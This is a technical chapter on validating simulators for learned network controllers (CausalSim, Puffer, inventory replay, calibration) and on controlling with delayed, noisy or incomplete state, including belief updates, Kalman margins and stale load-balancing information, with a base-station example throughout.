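At the base station, recorded channel quality is probably safe to replay, since it depends mainly on where people are. Recorded traffic is riskier because video players request lower quality when data arrive slowly, so a recording made while video had few blocks shows modest demand. In a simulator that replays this recording, a controller that gives video more blocks soon clears the queue and has blocks to spare for the sensors. At the real station, the players would switch to higher quality and use up the spare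 blocks.

### Separating hidden conditions from the controller's effect

CausalSim, the simulator that Alomar and colleagues built, treats the recorded speed as the product of two causes. One is the action $a_t$, here the chosen chunk. The other is a set of hidden conditions $u_t$, such as the capacity of the link and the amount of competing traffic. In symbols,

$$m_t = F_{\text{trace}}(a_t,u_t),\qquad o_{t+1}=F_{\text{system}}(o_t,m_t,a_t),$$

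where $m_t$ is the recorded speed and $o_t$ is the observed state of the player. To simulate a new algorithm, CausalSim estimates the hidden conditions at each step of an old session, keeps them fixed and calculates what the new algorithm's choices would have produced.

Nobody ever observes two different choices under exactly the same conditions, but random assignment makes it possible to estimate what the other choice would have done. Suppose that large chunks always download at some fixed but unknown multiple of the speed of small ones. A coin toss assigns half the sessions to small chunks, which average 3 megabits per second, and half to large chunks, which average 6. With enough sessions, both groups have nearly the same mix of fast and slow links, so the multiple must be about 2. A session that ran at 2.5 megabits per second with small chunks would therefore have reached about 5 with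 large ones.

This reasoning holds only if the hidden conditions have the same distribution under every algorithm. If the operator had assigned large chunks to customers with fast connections, the ratio would combine the effects of chunk size and connection, and no amount of extra data would separate them.

CausalSim applies the idea with three neural networks. The first estimates the hidden conditions from the action and the recorded speed. The second is trained to predict, from that estimate alone, which algorithm was running. Training penalises the first network when the second predicts correctly, so that the estimates stop containing information about the algorithm. The third network predicts the player's next state from its current state, the new action and the estimated conditions.

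Alomar and colleagues also prove that exact recovery is possible under certain assumptions. One is that the randomised data come from at least as many algorithms as there are possible actions, and from more if the hidden conditions have several dimensions. Puffer offers ten versions of each chunk, but the training data for each test came from only four algorithms, so the theorem does not cover those tests. The case for the practical version therefore depends on its measured accuracy.

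To test the simulators, the researchers withheld three algorithms, one at a time, and predicted each one's stall rate, the fraction of viewing time that users spend waiting. CausalSim's error ranged from 2 to 28 per cent, compared with 49 to 68 per cent for ordinary replay and 29 to 187 per cent for the plain neural network. It also ranked two similar algorithms in the wrong order. When the new algorithm behaved much like the recorded one, all three simulators did well, and the plain network was sometimes slightly better. CausalSim's advantage grew as the two algorithms' choices diverged.

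Alomar and colleagues then tested CausalSim live on Puffer, where an algorithm called BOLA1 had stalled 82 per cent more than BBA. They used CausalSim to evaluate over 150 settings of the two algorithms in two days and picked a new variant of BOLA1. Ordinary replay predicted that this variant would have 1.34 times BBA's stall rate, while CausalSim predicted about 0.63 times. When the variant ran on Puffer, its stall rate was 0.7 times BBA's.

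That is a good result for a case in which the simulators disagreed about which algorithm was better, but it comes from a single deployment. Puffer's audience had also changed since the original data was collected, so the deployment could test only the predicted comparison with BBA, not the absolute predictions. An error of up to 28 per cent may be acceptable for choosing between video algorithms, but it is large for checking a safety requirement that the controller passes by a narrow margin.

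CausalSim still assumes that the controller does not affect the hidden conditions. Alomar and colleagues give network routing as a case where this assumption fails, because sending data along a different path changes the links and the competing traffic. The same problem would arise at the base station if badly served users switched to another network, because the controller would then have changed how many people wanted data, which is one of the hidden conditions.

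The operator could collect suitable data by running the baseline with two, four or six spare emergency blocks, with the number chosen at random each hour. All three versions are simple rules that engineers can check in advance. Choosing by time of day would spoil the experiment because evening traffic differs from morning traffic.

### Controllers trained in simulation and tested live

Before CausalSim, Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020), in *Learning in situ*, used Puffer to test whether good results in simulation carried over to real viewers. In their main experiment, they randomly divided 637,189 video streams, totaling 13.1 years of viewing, among five algorithms.

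| Algorithm | How it was made | Time stalled | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBA | Hand-written rule | 0.19% | 16.56 dB |
| Pensieve | Reinforcement learning in simulation | 0.17% | 16.26 dB |
| Fugu | Hand-written planner with a predictor trained on Puffer's own data | 0.13% | 16.64 dB |

Pensieve beat BBA in tests by Pensieve's designers. On Puffer, its picture quality was lower than BBA's, and the difference in their stall rates could have been due to chance. Yan and colleagues note that the comparison somewhat favored the other algorithms, which aimed for the picture quality that the experiment measured and received information about the quality of upcoming chunks. Pensieve aimed for a high bitrate and did not receive that information.

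Fugu provides cleaner evidence. Yan and colleagues trained a second copy of it with the same design and goal, but on data from an emulator that replayed broadband recordings from the US Federal Communications Commission. With real viewers, the copy performed far worse than the original and worse than every other algorithm in the test.

One explanation is that the recordings were unrepresentative, since connection speeds on Puffer were distributed very differently. Yan and colleagues tested this by retraining Pensieve on recordings from Puffer, and Pensieve improved but remained significantly worse than BBA. Replayed speeds still leave out the effect of chunk size on speed, changes in delay and the reactions of other traffic.

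The live trial measured stall rates imprecisely because stalls are rare, occurring in only 4 per cent of streams. Even with about 2.5 years of viewing per algorithm, the margin of error on each stall rate was between 13 and 21 per cent of its value. A simulator avoids much of this noise by running every algorithm on the same recordings. But its results can agree closely and still all be wrong in the same direction, and running more episodes won't correct that.

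### When replay is justified

In inventory control, a program decides how much of each product to order. Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022) argue in *Deep Inventory Management* that customer demand, prices and delivery times are largely outside the program's control. A retailer can then replay last year's demand under any ordering rule and calculate the stock that would have resulted.

If this assumption holds, historical data are very informative. Madeka and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, replay estimates the average reward per product for every candidate rule to within

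$$(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\,T\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest possible rewards in one period, $T$ is the number of periods, $K$ is the number of candidate rules and $N$ is the number of products. The number of rules appears only inside a logarithm. With $\delta$ at 0.05, going from a thousand candidate rules to a million makes the bound only 29 per cent wider. The proof assumes that products are independent of one another, however. A holiday that raises demand for thousands of products at once breaks this assumption, so the retailer has less independent evidence than the product count suggests.

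Sales records also understate demand when stock runs out. A shop that stocks five units and sells all five may have had five interested customers or fifty. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025) therefore treats as exogenous only *uncensored* demand, meaning demand before stock limits cut it off. Madeka and colleagues estimate the missing demand from visits to the product's web page. If 5 per cent of visits normally lead to a sale and the page had 200 visits while the product was out of stock, they add ten units to the recorded demand.

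The base station has the same problem. A log of delivered data shows only the smaller of what users wanted to send and what the channel could carry, so the operator needs to record the data entering each queue as well as the data leaving it.

Replay becomes unreliable when the service customers receive affects their later demand. *gym-invmgmt* (2026), a collection of inventory test problems, calls this endogenous demand feedback. A shopper who finds an empty shelf may stop coming back, so an ordering rule that often leaves shelves empty can reduce future demand. Delivery times can also depend on the controller if its orders are large enough to strain a supplier. Treating demand and delivery times as independent of the controller is often reasonable for short periods and a small share of the market, but it is harder to justify when the controller serves every user at a site.

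Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts*, checked an Amazon inventory simulator against two real deployments, one covering about 20,000 products and the other about 100,000. They gave it the actual demand and delivery times and restarted it each week from the real stock levels. Its predictions of the total volume of arriving goods were off by 13.2 per cent in one deployment and 11.8 per cent in the other.

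The error was much larger for some quantities than for others. For each quantity, Wang and colleagues fitted a line through zero relating the real values to the simulated ones, so a slope of 1 means the simulated values have the right scale. An R² of 1 means perfect agreement between individual values.

| Quantity (first deployment) | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Units ordered | 0.70–0.71 | 0.24 |
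| Units arriving | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Units in stock | 0.90–0.91 | 0.81 |
| Units leaving stock through sales | 0.99–1.00 | 0.92 |

Simulated sales matched real sales almost perfectly, but this is weak evidence for the simulator because sales depend mostly on demand, and the simulator replays real demand. Orders, which the controller decides, matched poorly. Real orders were about 30 per cent smaller than simulated ones. A validation report that showed only sales would have hidden this difference.

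An imperfect simulator can still be useful. Wang and colleagues trained one forecasting model on simulated runs of the new ordering policy and another on real records from earlier policies. The model trained on simulated runs had lower error in both deployments, by 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points in one and 12.5 to 18.7 in the other. The simulated runs were therefore more useful training data, even though they were only approximate. This result concerns average volumes, though, and is weak evidence of how well the simulator predicts rare shortages.

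### Calibration and its limits

Calibration means adjusting a simulator's unknown settings until its output matches measurements of the real system. A good match doesn't prove that the settings are right, because different settings can produce the same output. Statisticians call this an identifiability problem.

Consider a single server with one queue, where jobs arrive at random at an average rate $\lambda$ and the server completes them at an average rate $\mu$. In the standard model, with exponentially distributed gaps between arrivals and exponentially distributed service times, the average number of jobs present and the average delay are

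$$L=\frac{\lambda}{\mu-\lambda},\qquad W=\frac{1}{\mu-\lambda}.$$

| Arrivals per second | Service rate per second | Average jobs present | Average delay | Jobs delayed over 300 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 4 | 0.5 s | 55% |
| 80 | 100 | 4 | 0.05 s | 0.25% |

An engineer who calibrates only against the average number of jobs can't tell these two systems apart, however many measurements they take. Yet one system delays more than half its jobs beyond 300 milliseconds, and the other delays almost none. Counting arrivals would distinguish them, because the average number of jobs equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average delay.

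Real networks have many more settings. When Zhang and colleagues tried to recover a radio simulator's settings from its measurements, the error ranged from a few per cent for the easiest setting to over 100 per cent for the buffer size. If a setting affects safety and the available measurements can't determine it, the operator can find a measurement that can. Otherwise the operator should require the controller to pass under every combination of settings that fits the data, because choosing only the best fit would hide the uncertainty.

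### A validation procedure

The operator should validate the simulator on data that was not used to calibrate it. They can set aside several complete weeks, including at least one busy week. Setting aside random tenths of a second would make the test too easy, because each is nearly identical to its neighbours in the calibration data.

The simulator should also run for the whole period the requirement covers. Wang and colleagues restarted theirs every week, so errors could not build up beyond that. R3 covers ten-minute episodes, so the simulator should start from a real set of queues, receive only external inputs such as channel quality, and run for the full ten minutes before anyone compares its queues with the recorded ones.

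How long a validated simulator stays valid is hard to predict. Yan and colleagues found that versions of Fugu trained up to 11 months earlier did as well as one retrained every day. But Puffer's audience changed enough between later experiments to affect the measured picture quality. The operator should repeat the comparison on new recordings instead of assuming the simulator stays valid for a fixed period.

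In the next test, the operator calibrates the simulator on data from all but one of the rules that have run at the station, then predicts the results of the held-out rule. The held-out rule is the one whose allocations differ most from the others', since Alomar and colleagues found that ordinary simulators' errors grew with that difference. If the learned controller differs from the baseline even more, the simulator's error for it is probably larger than the error measured in this test.

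R3 concerns rare events, so neither comparison can rely on averages alone. At the rate R3 permits, one station would have only about five failed episodes a year, too few for a precise check. The operator can instead compare the wait lengths reached in one episode in 10, one in 100 and one in 1,000, and pool data from similar stations. Suppose simulated waits at the one-in-1,000 level are 20 per cent shorter than real ones. If the simulator then predicts a one-in-10,000 wait of 250 milliseconds, the same error would put the true wait at about 313 milliseconds, over the limit. If the error grows from one level to the next, the true wait could be even longer.

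The operator should also check how the system responds to a deliberate change. Suppose the sensor slice delivers 120 kilobits per period with six blocks. Either the sensors have only 120 kilobits to send, or the channel is so poor that six blocks can carry no more. A simulator built on either explanation would reproduce the recorded deliveries. Giving the slice two extra blocks during randomly chosen quiet minutes would distinguish the two explanations, because deliveries would rise to 160 kilobits only if the channel had been the limit.

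Finally, the operator records the conditions under which the simulator passed these checks, failed them, or was not tested. For the base station, the record might look like this:

| Condition | Evidence | How to use the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary load, 6 to 14 emergency blocks | Held-out weeks and a held-out rule | Accept its results after allowing for the measured error |
| Sudden surge of emergency calls | Recordings of two incidents | Use it to find failures, but not to claim that they are rare |
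| More than 22 blocks for video | Very little, because the baseline rarely does it | Make no safety claim without more live data |
| Neighbouring station out of service | None, because the simulator models one station | Treat as outside the operating envelope |

This record should also include faults in the simulator. In the ONDT test, the speed per user dropped briefly whenever the number of active users changed. Catalan-Cid and colleagues attributed the drops to the emulator and disregarded them, which was reasonable for a test of the software chain. The same fault would matter a great deal in a test of R3, because a surge of emergency calls changes the number of active users.

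The operator should check the trained controller against this record before relying on its scores. Training favours whatever earns a high reward in the simulator, including actions that do well only because the simulator is wrong. If the baseline gives video more than 22 blocks in one period out of 1,000 and the learned controller does so in one out of five, much of the learned controller's apparent advantage may come from conditions in which nobody has checked the simulator. The operator then needs live data from those conditions, or a limit that keeps the controller out of them.

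## Controlling with estimated, delayed or incomplete state

Even a well-validated simulator gives misleading results if it passes the controller the true state. In service, the controller has only an estimate of the present state, which software called an estimator computes from past reports.

### Why the controller's information is wrong

| Cause | Example at the base station | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
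| Noise | A phone measures its channel as slightly better than it is | Combine several measurements, weighted by their accuracy |
| Delay | A queue report is 200 milliseconds old | Record its age and allow for what has happened since |
| Missing measurements | A report gets lost during a surge | Predict from the last report and widen the margin of error |
| Hidden quantities | Nobody knows how long a call will last | Estimate from past calls and revise as the call goes on |
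| Unapplied commands | The radio equipment acknowledges an allocation but keeps using the old one | Measure the allocation in force |

Inaccurate state estimates often have several causes at once. In network load balancing, where programs spread incoming requests over many servers, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that noisy measurements and partial observation make estimates of the servers' load inaccurate. Commands that were never applied are the easiest cause to overlook, because the controller's log looks correct. Zhang and colleagues encountered this problem in their work on OpenTwin.

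### Belief states

The partially observable Markov decision process adds observations to the ordinary model. $O(o\mid s',a)$ is the probability of observation $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$. In place of the state, the controller uses a belief, $b(s)$, the probability of each state. Tong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Federated Online Restless Bandit Framework for Cooperative Resource Allocation*, use this model for radio users who find out whether a channel is free only by selecting it. The update has two steps:

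$$\bar b(s')=\sum_s P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s),\qquad b'(s')=\frac{O(o\mid s',a)\,\bar b(s')}{\sum_x O(o\mid x,a)\,\bar b(x)}.$$

The first step predicts how the state has changed since the last update. The second multiplies each state's probability by the likelihood of the new observation in that state, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose the estimator gives a 90 per cent probability that the emergency callers have a clear channel. Over one period, a clear channel turns poor with probability 10 per cent, and a poor one turns clear with probability 20 per cent. The predicted probability of a clear channel is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 83 per cent. The phones then report that the channel is poor. They send this report 10 per cent of the time when the channel is clear and 70 per cent of the time when it is poor. Multiplying each state's predicted probability by the probability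 of the report gives 0.83 × 0.1 = 0.083 for clear and 0.17 × 0.7 = 0.119 for poor. Dividing each product by their sum gives updated probabilities of 41 per cent for clear and 59 per cent for poor.

A block carries 60 kilobits over a clear channel and 20 over a poor one, so the average under this belief is about 36. A controller that treated this average as the true figure would allocate seven blocks to clear 240 kilobits. There is a 59 per cent chance that the channel is poor, in which case seven blocks would deliver only 140 kilobits and leave 100 in the queue. Twelve blocks would clear the queue in either case.

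*Wireless-OptSG* (2026) handles imperfect channel data by splitting the true channel into an estimate and an error, then optimising the expected result given the estimate. This improves on optimising for the average channel because it includes the 100 kilobits left behind in the poor case. But it still optimises an average, so it doesn't enforce a per-episode limit such as R3.

Beliefs can also get very large. Three queues with 1,000 possible lengths each have a billion joint states. Chadaga and Modiano (2026), in *Load Balancing with Partial Queue Information*, describe a case with a much shorter equivalent. Their dispatcher, a program that assigns jobs to servers, receives a server's queue length only when it sends jobs there. Everything it can infer about that server then follows from two numbers, the last known queue length $q$ and the time $\tau$ since that observation. The belief is

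$$\omega=\delta(q)\,P^{\tau},$$

where $\delta(q)$ puts all the probability on length $q$ and $P$ contains the one-step transition probabilities.

For example, suppose a server had five jobs three steps ago, has received none since, and completes an average of one per step. If completions follow a Poisson distribution, as in Chadaga and Modiano's model, the server now has 2.1 jobs on average and an 18 per cent chance of being empty. This server is probably a better choice than one that had three jobs a moment ago, even though its last recorded queue was longer.

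The two-number summary works only when each observation is exact and the transition probabilities are known. When observations are noisy, older ones still add information. Even so, the age of each observation is easy to compute and is a useful input for a learned controller.

### A filter and the safety margin it implies

A Kalman filter applies the same two steps to quantities whose errors have a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution. It represents the whole belief with an estimate and a variance. Suppose the sensor queue should stay at or below 45 packets. The last estimate was 38 packets, with a variance of 4. Expected arrivals are 12 packets, with a variance of 5, and expected deliveries are 10. The filter therefore predicts a queue of 38 + 12 − 10 = 40 packets, with a variance of 4 + 5 = 9.

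A measurement then gives 50 packets, with a variance of 16. The filter moves its prediction towards the measurement by a fraction $K$ that depends on the two variances:

$$K=\frac{9}{9+16}=0.36,\qquad \hat q=40+0.36\,(50-40)=43.6,\qquad \sigma^2=(1-0.36)\times 9=5.76.$$

The standard deviation is 2.4 packets. The estimate of 43.6 is under the limit of 45, but the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound is 43.6 + 1.645 × 2.4, or about 47.5. The probability that the queue is already over the limit is 28 per cent. For 95 per cent confidence that the queue is within the limit, the controller would have to keep the estimate at or below about 41.

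The margin should depend on how uncertain the estimate is. If the next three reports go missing, the variance grows by 5 each period and the standard deviation rises to about 4.6, so the controller must keep the estimate below 37.5. A fixed margin would either waste capacity in normal service or be too small when reports fail. A safety filter can use the same bound to check a proposed allocation.

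The confidence level must be chosen to meet the requirement. A queue held exactly at its 95 per cent bound would exceed the limit in about one period in 20, or 300 times in a ten-minute episode. Limiting the chance of exceeding the limit to one in 10,000 per period requires a margin of 8.9 packets if the errors are Gaussian. That margin depends on the far tail of the error distribution, where engineers usually have the least data.

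The Gaussian assumption fails when the queue is nearly empty. An estimate of 2 packets with a standard deviation of 2.4 implies a 20 per cent probability of a negative number of packets. The assumption also fails when a channel is either clear or poor, when a counter stops at its maximum value, and when calls arrive in bursts. A particle filter can handle these cases. It simulates thousands of possible queues, weights each by how well it matches the latest report, and replaces unlikely ones with copies of likely ones. This takes more computation, and the filter still needs a realistic model of arrivals.

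The choice of error model can change whether a queue is judged to be over its limit. The base station's operating envelope assumes that every queue report is within 10 per cent of the truth, so a report of 50 packets means that the queue holds at least 45.5 and is certainly over the limit. The Gaussian filter puts the chance of this at only 28 per cent, because it allows for larger measurement errors and also uses its own prediction.

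That prediction may also be wrong. Suppose the radio equipment acknowledged the last allocation but never applied it. The ten packets that the filter subtracted are still waiting, so the prediction should have been 50, which matches the measurement, and the filter has averaged a correct measurement with a wrong prediction. A single gap of ten packets between measurement and prediction doesn't prove a fault, since random errors alone would produce one at least that large about once in 20 updates. Several consecutive gaps in the same direction are much stronger evidence.

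Engineers can test the estimator separately from the controller. In a simulator, where the true queue is available, they can count how often the queue exceeds the estimator's 95 per cent bound, which should be close to 5 per cent of the time. They should also check surges separately, because a filter that assumes average arrivals will underestimate the queue at the start of every surge, even if its bound holds about 95 per cent of the time over a whole day.

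### When an estimate can replace the true state

Certainty equivalence means using the best estimate as if it were the true state. It is optimal when the system is linear, the observations are linear in the state, the noise is Gaussian, and the cost is a sum of squares of the states and actions. A linear system follows $x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t$, where $x$ is the state, $u$ is the action and $w$ is random disturbance.

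The reason is easiest to see with one variable. If the true state has estimate $\hat x$ and error variance $\sigma^2$, its expected squared cost is

$$\mathbb{E}[x^2]=\hat x^2+\sigma^2.$$

In this linear setting, the action affects the estimate $\hat x$ but not its uncertainty $\sigma^2$. The uncertainty adds the same penalty to every action, so it can't change which action is best. An engineer can therefore design the estimator and the controller separately, then connect them.

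This argument fails when there is a hard limit, because the probability of crossing it depends on both the estimate and its standard deviation. If the estimate is 43 packets and the limit is 45, there is almost no chance of exceeding the limit with a standard deviation of 0.5, but a 34 per cent chance with a standard deviation of 5. The best action differs between the two cases, but a certainty-equivalent controller takes the same action in both. The linearity assumption also fails, because queues can't be negative and the station can't assign more than 30 blocks.

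A controller's actions can also affect the information it receives. Tong and colleagues call certainty equivalence suboptimal when the behaviour of the channels is unknown, because it doesn't explore. A user who always picks the channel with the best estimate may never find out that another has improved. At the base station, occasionally giving the sensors an extra block would show whether they have more data to send, though the operator would have to limit these experiments while emergency calls are waiting.

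### Choosing the controller's inputs

| Design | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the estimate as true | Errors are small and the system is far from any limit | The same action for a small and a large error |
| Supply the estimate and its error | The estimator's error figures are reliable | False confidence if those figures are too small |
| Supply a history of reports, or use a network with memory | Nobody has a good model for an estimator | Training must cover the delays and gaps found in service |
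| Add recent actions to the latest report | The delay is known | Wrong predictions if a command was not applied |
| Give the true state only to the critic during training | Training takes place in a simulator | No extra information in service |

Pensieve and Aurora both receive a history of recent measurements. A recurrent network instead carries a set of numbers from one decision to the next and learns what to store in them. Either approach can learn patterns that an engineer would miss, such as a channel that always recovers after a few seconds. But the memory has no labelled estimate of its error that an engineer can inspect, and the network's response to a long gap in the reports depends on whether its training included such gaps.

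The critic estimates future reward, much as a safety critic estimates future cost. Developers use it only to train the controller, so it can safely receive the simulator's true queue lengths. It should also receive the controller's inputs, because two stations with identical queues have different expected future rewards if one controller has a fresh report and the other has had none for half a second.

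Engineers can combine these designs. A sensible starting point for the base station is to give the controller each estimate, its error, the age of the last report and the allocations in force since then, and to train it with a critic that receives the true state. The controller may not use the error figure well, even when it is supplied. Small errors in the estimate are most dangerous where the controller's output changes abruptly, which is one reason Zangooei, Weil and colleagues checked CMARS for robustness.

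### Old reports and crowded queues

Suppose 240 kilobits of emergency data arrive over a poor channel just before a measurement, and each report takes 200 milliseconds to reach the controller. The controller then allocates twelve blocks, which clear the queue over the next 100 milliseconds. By then the data have waited up to 300 milliseconds, the most that requirement R3 allows, so one block fewer would have violated it. The next two reports still show 240 kilobits because they predate the delivery. A controller that relies on them allocates twelve blocks to an empty queue two more times while the other slices wait.

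Adding recent actions to the state fixes this. If reports are exact and always $k$ periods old, the controller can use

$$(s_{t-k},\,a_{t-k},\,\ldots,\,a_{t-1})$$

as its state. The old state and the actions since then determine the probabilities for the present state, so the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process again. With a delay of two periods and 496 possible allocations, there are 246,016 possible action histories, too many for a convenient lookup table but not for a neural network. If the delay varies, the controller also needs the age of each report.

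When many dispatchers share the same old data, they can overload a server that was recently idle. *How Useful is Old Information?* (Mitzenmacher, 2000) models servers whose queue lengths appear on a shared board that updates at fixed intervals. Sending each job to the shortest queue worked best with current data, but with even slightly old data it did worse than choosing a server at random, especially under heavy load. The cause was what Mitzenmacher calls herd behaviour. Every job that arrived between updates went to the few servers that had looked idle, and those soon had the longest queues.

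Picking two servers at random and sending the job to the one with the shorter recorded queue avoided much of the problem, because it spreads jobs more widely. Over a wide range of update intervals, comparing two servers worked better than comparing three. Mitzenmacher also tested a centralised rule that adds each assigned job to the board immediately. This rule did even better when the data were old, for the same reason that knowing its recent actions helps the base station.

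In *Balanced allocation*, Diwan, Raghavan and Upfal (2026) simulated 1,000 servers at 95 per cent load and found that delay and noise had very different effects. The short delay left the data about one arrival per server behind, and the long delay about five. To simulate noise, they treated two queues as equal if their lengths differed by no more than ten jobs. The table gives the average number of jobs per server.

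| Servers compared | Current data | Short delay | Long delay | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (random choice) | 18.75 | 19.11 | 18.87 | 19.15 |
| 2 | 3.24 | 3.84 | 5.88 | 7.16 |
| 3 | 2.40 | 3.40 | 6.57 | 6.57 |
| 4 | 2.11 | 3.40 | 7.42 | 6.27 |

Comparing more servers still shortened the queues with noise, but lengthened them with a long delay because it made crowding more likely. An engineer who tested only with noise would choose four comparisons, which is the second-worst choice under the long delay.

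The pattern of delay matters as well as its average. Mitzenmacher found much less crowding when each job used data of a random age than when all the data had the same age, although the average age was equal. With random ages, jobs that arrived together had different information and went to different servers. Simulating a constant delay as a random one can therefore hide a crowding problem.

### A controller trained for delay

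Reinforcement learning can find a compromise between sending jobs to the shortest queue and choosing a queue at random. Tahir, Cui and Koeppl (2022), in *Learning Mean-Field Control for Delayed Information Load Balancing in Large Queuing Systems*, simulated many dispatchers and servers. Each server can hold five jobs and drops any that arrive when it is full. Servers broadcast their queue lengths at fixed intervals of 1 to 10 time units, where one unit is the average time to serve a job. Between broadcasts, each dispatcher keeps using the same two randomly chosen servers and their last reported queue lengths.

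The learned policy receives the arrival rate and the fraction of servers with each queue length. It outputs a rule that gives every dispatcher the probability of choosing each server for every possible pair of reported lengths. Training on these fractions, instead of on individual servers, keeps the problem the same size however large the system gets. Tahir and colleagues prove that the approximation becomes exact as the numbers of servers and dispatchers grow. They trained a separate policy for each delay with proximal policy optimisation, a standard method that limits how much the policy changes in each update. One training run took about 35 hours on 20 processor cores.

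| Time between broadcasts | Learned policy against the shorter of two queues | Learned policy against random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About equal in large systems | Fewer dropped jobs |
| 3 or more | Fewer dropped jobs | Fewer dropped jobs |

Every policy performed worse as the delay grew, except that random choice hardly changed in the largest systems. The learned policy kept its advantage in further tests with about 1,000 servers and no more dispatchers than servers, although the theory assumes far more dispatchers.

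This is good evidence that a controller can learn to handle a known, fixed delay. It doesn't show what happens when the delay in deployment differs from the one in training, because each policy was tested at the delay it was trained on. The policy also received exact figures at each broadcast, and Tahir and colleagues left partial observability to future work. In a follow-up, *Sparse Mean Field Load Balancing in Large Localized Queueing Systems* (Tahir, Cui and Koeppl, 2023), each dispatcher had information only from neighbouring queues and could either keep its jobs or send them to a random neighbour.

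A single base station has only one allocator, so this kind of crowding can't happen inside it. The crowding could happen across a network if several stations moved users to whichever neighbour last reported a light load.

### Scheduling jobs of uncertain length

A scheduler for one server can minimise the average time jobs spend in the system by always running the one with the least work left. This rule, called shortest remaining processing time, requires knowing how long each job will take. Scully, Grosof and Mitzenmacher (2021), in *Uniform Bounds for Scheduling with Job Size Estimates*, studied what happens when only estimates are available.

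Suppose a job has an estimated length of 10 minutes but really takes 100. After 10 minutes, its estimated remaining time reaches zero and then turns negative. Every other job has a positive estimate, so the scheduler keeps running the long job. A one-minute job that arrives at minute 12 waits 88 minutes. If true lengths $S$ vary widely, such delays dominate the average. Scully and colleagues prove that if estimates can be as low as a fraction $\beta$ of the true length, with $\beta$ below 1, some pattern of errors makes the average time in the system at least

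$$\frac{\lambda(1-\beta)^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[S^2],$$

where $\lambda$ is the arrival rate. No fixed multiple of the optimal average covers every case.

Their remedy changes the priority of jobs that overrun. If $z$ is the estimated length and $a$ is the time already served, the scheduler runs the job with the smallest value of

$$\min\{|z-a|,\ z\}.$$

At minute 12, the overrunning job has a value of 2, so a new job with an estimate of one minute goes first. The value rises to 10 and stays there. If estimates lie between $\beta$ and $\alpha$ times the true length, the average time in the system is at most $3.5\,\alpha/\beta$ times the optimum, and it approaches the optimum as the estimates improve. A simpler rule ranks jobs by their original estimates without updating them. Its bound is $1.5\,\alpha/\beta$, but it may not reach the optimum even with perfect estimates.

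For estimates between half and twice the true length, these bounds are 14 and 6 times the optimum. They are worst-case guarantees, so typical results may be much better. The bounds only cover average times, so they don't rule out starvation.

A learned scheduler trained on true job lengths could have the same fault, because no job in its training would have had less than zero minutes left. The network could learn what an overrun means if it received the original estimate and the elapsed time as separate inputs and its training included overruns.

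### Keeping the true state out of the controller

Published tests of learned radio allocators often give the controller better channel data than it would have in service. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Scheduling via Weight Anchoring*, Gracla, Beck and colleagues (2023) trained a scheduler that divides resource blocks among users and must also serve rare priority messages. They assumed perfect estimates of each user's channel and acknowledged that a real system may have errors or delays. "Robust" in the title mainly refers to whether the scheduler remembers how to handle priority messages, so the results provide little evidence about how it performs when channel reports are wrong.

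*Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) makes the same assumption for its learned allocator. It notes that estimated and delayed channel data would make the problem partially observable, and that the allocator would then need a recurrent network or explicit belief tracking. Both papers state the assumption clearly, but an operator who reads only the performance figures may miss it.

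The main check is that the simulated controller receives only what the live estimator would supply, with the same delay, errors and gaps. Engineers can start by listing each of the controller's inputs and finding its source in the live system.

| Input | What a leaking simulator supplies | What the station can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency queue | Exact present length | An estimate from a report up to 200 milliseconds old |
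| Capacity per block | Exact value for the next period | A reported average that may be three times too high |
| Current allocation | The last command | The measured allocation, if the equipment reports it |
| Time until the next call | The next entry in the simulator's event list | Nothing |

The simulator should pass its true state through a model of the measurements and then through the same estimator code that runs at the station. The scoring program can still read the true state directly.

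A simple test can find leaks that the list misses. Engineers run an episode twice with the same random numbers, but in the second run they add 100 kilobits to the true emergency queue just after a measurement. The allocations must be identical until the first report that could include the change reaches the controller. If they differ sooner, information about the true state is leaking to the controller.

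If the estimator's arrival model and error variances come from the simulator's settings, it will be more accurate in simulation than at the station. Engineers should fit the estimator to recorded reports, as they would for live service, then test it on traffic that doesn't exactly match its model. They can also run it on recorded reports from the station and check that the estimates, gaps and ages resemble those in the simulation.

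### Finding where the baseline becomes better

Once the information is realistic, engineers can make it progressively worse. They run the learned controller and the baseline on the same simulated episodes with the same errors, because the baseline also relies on reported queues and channel quality. They then plot the failure rate of each against the size of the error. Both rates will usually rise as the errors grow.

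Such a crossing appears in the results from Diwan and colleagues. With current data, comparing four servers gave queues 35 per cent shorter than comparing two. With the short delay, the queues were 11 per cent shorter, and with the long delay they were 26 per cent longer, so the better rule changed somewhere between the two delays. In their wider tests, the crossing also depended on load, so one curve at average traffic isn't enough.

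For the base station, the tests should extend well past the envelope. Engineers might vary the queue error from zero to 30 per cent, the age of measurements from zero to 500 milliseconds, and true block capacity from the reported value down to a fifth of it. They should also remove up to ten reports in a row and leave some acknowledged commands unapplied. They should test each error separately, then combine those likely to occur together, such as a surge of calls and missing reports.

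Persistent errors need their own tests. Averaging 100 reports reduces independent errors of 10 per cent to about 1 per cent, but leaves a constant error of 10 per cent unchanged. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Resource Allocation in Uplink Carrier Aggregation* (2025) compared the two kinds of error in a learned allocator's measurements of signal strength relative to interference and noise. When the errors averaged zero, throughput stayed close to the result with perfect information. A constant overestimate of 1 decibel made the allocations more aggressive and slightly raised throughput early in training, while an equal underestimate made them more cautious and lowered it.

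That test is weak evidence about late emergency data because it had one user, 25 metres from the base station, and measured total throughput. A 1-decibel error is also small. It changes the signal ratio by about 26 per cent and the channel's theoretical capacity by at most that much. By comparison, the callers behind the building had only a third of their reported capacity.

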